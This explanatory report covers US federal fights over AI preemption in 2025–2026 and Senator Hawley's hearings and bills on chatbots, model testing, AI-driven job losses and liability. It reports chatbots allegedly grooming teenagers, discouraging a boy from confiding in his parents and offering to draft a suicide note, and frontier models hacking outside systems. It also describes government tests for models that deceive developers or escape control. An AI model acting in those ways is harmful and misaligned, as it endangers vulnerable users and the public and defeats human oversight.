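On June 24, Hawley promised on *War Room* to get the moratorium out of the bill. He, Blackburn and Rand Paul of Kentucky then asked John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, to remove it. The Texas Tribune (2025) pointed out that most of the 47 Democrats were ready to vote against the moratorium, so opponents needed only a few of the 53 Republicans.

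Cruz tried to win Blackburn over. On Sunday, June 29, they agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image or voice. Blackburn said she was "pleased" with the exemptions, Axios (2025) reported. She also hoped that Cruz would now help to pass her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

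At 9:55 that evening the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, published *The AI Moratorium*, an analysis of the new text. Arnold and Bullock (2025) noted that the exemptions applied only to laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. One of the laws Blackburn most wanted to save was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Its burden falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a court could easily find it disproportionate. At the very least, they wrote, companies would sue to find out. They added that the new wording might remove protection from some general laws that the earlier text had spared.

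Defenders of the deal thought critics were asking for too much. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* calls the language reasonable and warns that detailed exemptions only encourage other groups to demand their own.

### June 30 and July 1, 2025

Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, in The Verge, gives the most detailed account of the next day. At 8 a.m. on Monday, Mike Davis phoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. Bannon had thought the matter was settled, but Davis told him that the compromise was "actually worse than the original" and that they had to kill it.

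They spent hours on air attacking the "AI amnesty" and urging viewers to call their senators. After Davis's first appearance, Bannon spoke to Blackburn by phone and promised her his audience's support if she abandoned the deal. Meanwhile, the Senate had begun a "vote-a-rama", a session in which senators can force votes on unlimited amendments to a budget bill.

By 2 p.m. technology lobbyists were hearing that Blackburn would try to remove the moratorium. Around 6 p.m. Bannon announced on *War Room* that she had turned against it, while a Republican aide was telling reporters that she still supported the deal. At 8 p.m. Blackburn came out against the moratorium in a statement, saying the language could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". An hour later she and Cantwell filed an amendment to strike it.

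The 47 Democrats plus Hawley, Paul and Blackburn made 50 votes, one too few because a tie defeats an amendment. Three other amendments, on school vouchers, aviation safety and the White House budget office, failed 50–50 that night. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, then announced her support for Blackburn's amendment, which made 51. The Congressional Record (2025) also lists Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, as a cosponsor, but does not record when she joined. If she joined before Collins announced her support, the amendment already had a majority.

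Cruz had still not given up around 10 p.m., when he told a reporter, "The night is young." His side hoped Trump would publicly support the compromise. Cruz later said the president had called it "a terrific agreement". Lobbyists heard that a statement would come at 1 a.m., but Trump said nothing.

Cruz began speaking at 4:04 a.m., according to the Senate Press Gallery log (2025). Voting began five minutes later, and at 4:24 the Senate adopted the amendment 99–1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only no vote. The rest of the bill passed shortly after noon, when Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie.

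The 99–1 vote overstated opposition to preemption. Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Once the amendment had 51 votes, a Republican who opposed it could no longer save the moratorium and would only have gone on record as siding with technology companies against children's groups. Because Trump had stayed silent, no one could claim to be voting out of loyalty to him either. The margin still helped the winners somewhat, because they had feared that Thune would restore the moratorium in a final package of changes. That would have been much harder after a 99–1 vote than after a 51–49 vote.

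### What changed Blackburn's mind?

Bannon and Davis claimed credit for the victory. Republican staff members and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that the two men were entirely responsible, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute broadly agreed. Davis said that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. That averages 90 contacts per senator, which is noticeable but not overwhelming. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her to leave the deal.

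LawAI's analysis explains Blackburn's withdrawal better than Bannon's call does. It appeared the night before he called her, and it showed that the deal might not protect the laws she had negotiated to save. Advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders on Monday. An analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributes her decision to a letter in which 130 organizations raised the same objection to the "undue or disproportionate burden" clause. Cruz refused to remove the clause, and Blackburn withdrew. Her statement fits this explanation, since she called the language unacceptable "to those who need these protections the most".

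Blackburn had also been under pressure at home and from other Republicans for weeks. Seventeen Republican governors had written to Senate leaders against the moratorium. So had 40 state attorneys general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, though Nguyen counts 37. Tennessee's attorney general had joined Blackburn and Cantwell at a public discussion of the dangers on June 18. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) attributes much of the moratorium's defeat to this broad opposition, which also included churches, labor unions and more than 100 consumer and children's groups. But most of these groups had spoken out before Blackburn made her deal, so their pressure alone cannot explain why she broke it a day later.

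Bannon and Davis probably mattered more in making it safe for her to reverse her position. A Republican who broke an agreement that Trump liked could expect punishment, and Bannon was offering her the support of Trump's most committed voters. Davis also told AP that he had texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from David Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Cruz. If that message kept Trump quiet, it may have been the populists' most important contribution, but the evidence for the message is Davis's own account.

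Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, argued that the vote was much more a victory for opponents of Big Tech than for AI safety, the effort to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI. Blackburn had been willing to accept a moratorium that spared laws on children and artists, and the newsletter thought that one aimed only at laws on extreme risks would probably have passed. The compromise between Cruz and Blackburn supports this view, since it exempted no laws on extreme risks. But those laws survived too, and some of the most important state laws of the next year dealt with extreme risks.

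### The defense bill

Guthrie and Cruz said they would try again. In November 2025, House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill. Trump backed the idea and called for one federal standard instead of 50 state systems.

The limits were harder to pass in the defense bill than through reconciliation because the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven from Democrats. The populists also had more experienced allies by then. Hawley and Greene objected again, and so did Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida.

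DeSantis criticized the moratorium in June, citing child-safety rules on AI that he had signed. In November he called preemption a subsidy to Big Tech that would stop states from protecting children, political speech, and local power and water supplies. He was preparing AI legislation for Florida, so he was defending his authority as governor as well as a principle. His opposition also made it harder to describe state regulation as a project of California and New York.

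House leaders dropped the idea in early December. During the attempt, LawAI had concluded that a new moratorium would have no realistic chance without substantive federal rules to accompany it.

### Trump's executive order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order that used the powers he already had. He gave federal agencies these main instructions:

- **Lawsuits:** The attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they interfered with interstate commerce.
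- **A list of laws:** The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days. The order singled out Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems for criticism.
- **Money:** The Commerce Department was to withhold some leftover broadband funds from states with such laws, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
- **Federal standards:** The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting rule for AI models that would override state rules. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
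- **Legislation:** Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, were to draft a proposal for Congress to preempt conflicting state laws.

The proposal to Congress exempted state laws on child safety, most rules on data centers, and the states' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions addressed some of the populists' objections, but they applied only to the proposed legislation, so they did not bar the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

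The order's main weakness, which DeSantis pointed out before Trump signed it, was that a president cannot preempt state law by executive order. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but an executive order is an instruction to the president's own officials. A state AI law stays in force until Congress overrides it, an agency overrides it using power granted by Congress, or a court strikes it down. The interstate commerce argument was also uncertain. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sold in the state, although most of the farms it affected were elsewhere.

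The threat to withhold money was more immediate. Cruz's Senate text had also relied on withholding money, but in July Congress refused to attach that condition to broadband funds. A state that lost money could argue in court that the administration was imposing a condition Congress had rejected.

### What became of preemption by December 2026

The White House followed the order with a framework for federal legislation, but Republicans did not unite behind it. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* complains that Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which bears the president's name, was the "foremost opponent" of his AI policy. Axios reported that in May 2026 the prevailing view inside the White House was still that the country should overturn most state AI laws.

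States continued to regulate AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest AI developers, in the same month as Trump's order. By November 2026, the state had opened registration for these companies, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From January 1, 2027, the law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California has required published frameworks since January 2026 and allows 15 days for incident reports. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

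Frazier and Thierer had warned in June 2025 about this combination of reports in New York and audits in Illinois. The rules differ, as they predicted, but a company that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's 15-day one. New York's revenue threshold also exempts the startups they were most worried about.

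## What did Hawley's hearings and bills try to do?

Hawley used his hearings to put testimony against the AI companies on the public record. His main bills would keep AI companions away from children, require developers to submit frontier models to government testing, and require a count of the jobs AI replaces. None had become law by December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and Hawley would have to reintroduce them.

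### Hawley and Blumenthal

Hawley worked on AI most regularly with Richard Blumenthal. In September 2023 they published a plan for an independent federal body that would license developers of the most powerful models. In September 2024, when Democrats still controlled the Senate, Blumenthal chaired a Judiciary subcommittee on technology and Hawley was its senior Republican. *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, describes their September 17 hearing as the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress. The witnesses were Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, and former employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta.

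William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, told the senators in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that OpenAI and its rivals were raising billions of dollars to build artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. TechTarget reported that he thought such a system could plausibly arrive in as little as three years, and that he warned it could conduct cyberattacks on its own or help people create new biological weapons. He also said "security was not prioritized" while he was at the company, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024).

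His warning about cyberattacks soon looked less speculative. Roll Call reported that by September 2026, AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their frontier models hacked outside companies and government websites.

Republicans won the Senate in November 2024, and Hawley became chairman of the Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. He could now choose the subjects of its hearings and call most of the witnesses.

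### Copyrighted books

On July 16, 2025, Hawley's subcommittee examined how AI companies obtained the books they used to train their models. Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer for authors suing Meta, described how companies downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. The novelist David Baldacci said his son had asked ChatGPT for a plot in the style of a Baldacci novel and received one within seconds. Hawley called the companies' conduct the largest theft of intellectual property in American history.

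No AI company testified. In court, the companies relied on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without the owner's consent, especially for a new purpose. Edward Lee, a law professor, told the subcommittee that AI training could qualify as fair use and that Congress should let the courts decide.

Two federal judges had ruled on the question in June. One found that Anthropic's training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The other ruled for Meta because the authors offered too little evidence that its models hurt the market for their books. These rulings supported Hawley's complaint about piracy more than his view that companies need permission to train on a book at all.

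Five days after the hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which would let people sue companies that train AI on their personal data or copyrighted works without their express consent.

### Meta's chatbot rules

On August 14, 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules let a chatbot have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and praise a child's attractiveness, though they did not let it describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed the document was genuine but said the passages were errors that contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

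That explanation was hard to accept. The passages may have contradicted another Meta policy, but Reuters also found that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, along with its chief ethicist.

Hawley opened an investigation the next day. He asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for every draft of the rules, a list of the products they governed, reports of incidents involving minors, and the names of the people responsible. He also asked what Meta had told regulators. Later that month, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations or discuss self-harm with teenagers.

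### The parents' testimony

Three parents testified before Hawley's subcommittee on September 16, 2025. One of them was Megan Garcia, whose son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14. He had been using Character.AI, a service that lets people talk with invented characters. Garcia said he was "manipulated and sexually groomed by chatbots designed by an AI company to seem human", K-12 Dive reported.

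Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. Raine said Adam had started using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it. He said the chatbot discouraged Adam from turning to his parents and offered to draft a suicide note. A mother from Texas, who testified as Jane Doe, said her autistic son began to harm himself after using Character.AI. She said that when she sued, the company tried to force the case into private arbitration and limit its liability to $100.

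Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told senators that chatbots that constantly agree with young people can deprive them of practice in dealing with others.

On the day of the hearing, OpenAI announced that it was building a system to estimate users' ages and give teenagers a more restricted ChatGPT. But in November it denied in court that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those referrals do not refute his father's account, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and still continue a harmful conversation.

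Character.AI pointed to its safety features and to notices telling users that its characters were not real. In October it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. In January 2026, the two companies agreed to settle lawsuits by Garcia and other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

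### The GUARD Act

Hawley followed the hearing with a bill to ban AI companions for minors. A person familiar with his plans told Axios that his office thought measures focused on harm to children had the best chance of passing (Axios' *Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill*). He introduced the bill, called the GUARD Act, on October 28, 2025, with Blumenthal and four other senators from both parties.

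The sponsors of Hawley's chatbot bill overstated how many teenagers rely on chatbots for company. *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), published by Senator Hawley's office, quotes Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, as saying that nearly 70% of teenagers use them "as a substitute for friendship." But a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that one in three teenagers had used AI companions for social interaction and relationships of any kind, according to K-12 Dive.

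The first version would have required age checks for nearly every chatbot, including those people use for homework or office work. Before the committee vote, Hawley proposed a replacement text, Senate Judiciary Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which limited the checks to AI companions but raised the fines. The main changes, from the texts published by Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2025) and U.S. Congress, were these:

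| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their age | Users of almost any chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| When a chatbot must disclose that it is not human | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Sexual content offense | Designing, developing or offering a chatbot that risks drawing minors into sexual conduct | Offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexual conduct or shows them sexual material |
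| Self-harm and violence offense | Designing, developing or offering a chatbot that encourages, promotes or coerces suicide, self-harm or violence by anyone | Offering a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide, self-harm or violence |
| Maximum fine for each offense or civil violation | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Under both versions, prosecutors would have to prove that a company knew about the danger or recklessly disregarded it. These crimes would carry fines but no prison terms.

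The new text defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" and meets at least one of two conditions. The first is that it persistently expresses affection or attachment, or takes part in exchanges where users disclose their emotions. The second is that it keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

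Providers of AI companions would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners proved they were adults, and then recheck ages periodically. They could use a government ID, a bank or credit card account, or an age already verified by an app store or the maker of a phone's operating system, but a typed-in birth date would not be enough. Every chatbot, companion or not, would have to tell users that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services, and could not claim to be a licensed professional.

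The definition clearly covers Character.AI but may not cover ChatGPT, which people use for many purposes. If a teenager confides in ChatGPT and it responds as a friend would, it may count as a companion under the first condition. If a court ruled that it doesn't, the ban would not have kept Adam Raine from using it. The criminal offenses would still apply, because they cover all chatbots.

It is also unclear whether the bill would cover educational chatbots used in schools. Hawley said it would not, K-12 Dive reported, but the bill's definition does not exempt them. A history tutor that speaks as Abraham Lincoln for a whole term might meet the second condition. Washington and Oregon included an exemption for educational chatbots in their own laws.

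The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to the first version of the bill because everyone, including adults, would have to identify themselves before using a chatbot. It also argued that repeated checks would force companies to keep sensitive data or collect it again, and that hackers could steal it. After the changes, EFF acknowledged that the bill was narrower but still opposed it because many people lack a current ID or an account at a major bank, and others would give up a service rather than lose their anonymity. EFF also feared that small developers would block all teenagers to avoid a $250,000 fine.

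Hawley defended the bill at the committee meeting as a "targeted, tailored effort to protect our kids", according to PYMNTS. The bill addresses part of the privacy objection. Companies could collect only the data they need, could not sell or share it, and could rely on an app store's earlier check instead of asking for an ID themselves. But adults would still have no sure way to use a companion anonymously.

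It is unclear whether the ban would survive a free-speech challenge. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, but that law covered material that states may already keep from minors, and most conversations with an AI companion are not obscene. In May 2025 a federal judge in Garcia's case declined to rule at that early stage that a chatbot's words were protected speech.

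The ban also leaves parents no choice, even if, in EFF's example, they want an isolated teenager to practice conversation with a chatbot. Two days before the committee vote, Ted Cruz and three other senators introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would give parents "family accounts" to supervise children under 13. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, also favors parental controls and safeguards against documented harms over age checks and bans. Parental controls work only if parents know what their children are using. The GUARD Act would protect children even when their parents don't know, but it would also keep them out when their parents approve.

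The Judiciary Committee approved the revised bill unanimously on April 30, 2026. According to Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, more than 400 parents had written to support it, and Garcia and Maria Raine, Adam's mother, attended the vote. Members of the House introduced a matching bill the same day.

The GUARD Act has been on the Senate's calendar since May 11, according to Bill Sponsor, with no reported floor vote by December. Meanwhile, the House passed its own child-safety package in June (PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). In August a Senate committee approved four competing proposals, some on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

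### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on September 29, 2025, to make developers submit their most powerful systems to testing by the Department of Energy. The bill covers any system whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to perform that many. Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had repealed, used the same threshold for its general reporting rule.

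On request, developers would have to hand over whatever the department needed for the tests. This could include:

- the system's code and the data used to train it
- its weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds
- the software that runs it
- details of its training and design

A developer that did not cooperate could not sell the system, release it or give outsiders access to it. The fine for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day.

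The department would run classified tests and try to break through each system's safeguards as a skilled attacker would. It would look for signs that a system could escape human control, deceive its developers, help foreign enemies or threaten critical infrastructure. The bill also lists serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and "healthy labor markets" among the dangers, although testing a model can reveal little about how employers will use it.

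The bill would not itself create a license. A system could do badly in every test and still go on sale if its developer had cooperated. But critics of federal licensing have reason to object. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests, so the department could argue that a developer had not fully taken part until they were complete. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress, including licensing requirements. It would also have to prepare options for controlling superintelligence, and the bill names nationalization as one.

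The senators reply that companies should not be the only judges of their own products. In a September 2026 letter asking congressional leaders for a vote, they cited the recent hacking by AI agents and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence before it writes permanent rules, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

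The demand for weights also creates a security risk, because anyone who stole them could run the model without its developer's controls. A department holding several companies' weights would be an obvious target for spies, though the Energy Department does have experience with such secrets because it oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories.

The bill is weaker on systems that companies use only internally. Developers would have to join the program once they took steps to begin training, but the ban on deployment would apply only when a system left their custody. A company could therefore use a dangerous model internally while the department was still testing it. At Hawley's hearing on September 30, 2026, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use, Roll Call reported.

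The Risk Evaluation Act went to Cruz's Commerce Committee. Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support it at the September 30 hearing. House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned against rules that would "smother American innovation", and Solender reported that Johnson planned no action on AI before the November election. Stanciuc reported that senators in both parties expected no AI bill to move soon (*Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

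*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that other senators were negotiating a stronger bill that would let the government block unsafe models but also override state AI laws. The Risk Evaluation Act contains no preemption clause, so Hawley could support it without abandoning his defense of the states.

### The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act

On November 5, 2025, Hawley and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced a bill to count the jobs that AI eliminates and creates. It would apply to publicly traded companies and federal agencies, and the Labor Department would decide which private companies to include. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the text in U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), they would report how many people they had:

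- laid off because AI had replaced or automated their work
- hired because of AI
- begun to retrain because of AI

They would also report jobs that were filled in the previous quarter but that they had decided not to refill because AI could do the work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish the results within 60 days of the quarter's end. The effect in each category must be "substantially due" to AI, a phrase the bill does not define.

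Suppose an insurance company cuts 400 jobs in one quarter:

- **Claims (120 jobs):** Software now processes the claims, and the company lays off the clerks who used to do it. These layoffs clearly count.
- **Call center (90 jobs):** A chatbot answers many of the calls, but the company has also lost customers and receives fewer calls. The bill gives no way to decide whether AI was a substantial cause.
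- **Marketing (80 jobs):** The company lays off staff to pay for its AI software, but the software does none of their work. These layoffs do not count, because AI did not replace what the employees did.
- **Document review (60 jobs):** Employees resigned last quarter, and the company leaves their jobs empty because AI can review the documents. These count as unfilled jobs, not as layoffs.
- **Branch offices (50 jobs):** The company closes offices in a region where it no longer sells insurance. These do not count.

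The company could report 60 unfilled jobs and either 120 or 210 layoffs, depending on how it treated the call center. It might credit AI for the cuts if it wanted to impress investors, or blame falling sales if it feared senators or unions. The bill has no penalty for false or missing reports.

Warner replied that Congress needs better data to make good policy. Even imperfect reports could reveal a trend if companies answered the same questions consistently each quarter. The bill also covers unfilled jobs, which Hawley had left out of his September 2025 speech, so the reports would show some of the drop in hiring of young people. If a company planned to add 50 graduate jobs but never created them, the reports still wouldn't count them, because no one had held those jobs before.

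The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions and has not become law.

### Liability

In September 2025 Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people harmed by AI systems sue the developers under federal product liability law.

A year later he prepared a narrower bill about hacking by AI agents. It would make companies liable for recklessly designing an agent and users liable for recklessly deploying one. Anyone who used an agent to commit criminal hacking would face the criminal penalties for that crime. Hawley and Murphy had introduced the bill by October 1, 2026 (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

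Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said at the September 30 hearing that existing criminal law might not be enough because some hacking laws require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts in a way no one planned. He recommended strict liability, which would make developers pay for the damage even if they had not been careless. Hawley's bill would still require victims to prove recklessness.

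Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined Hawley's invitation to the hearing. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before and that it supported federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". Most of the subcommittee's other Republicans gave more weight to competition with China. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears about AI but said the country "must continue to innovate".
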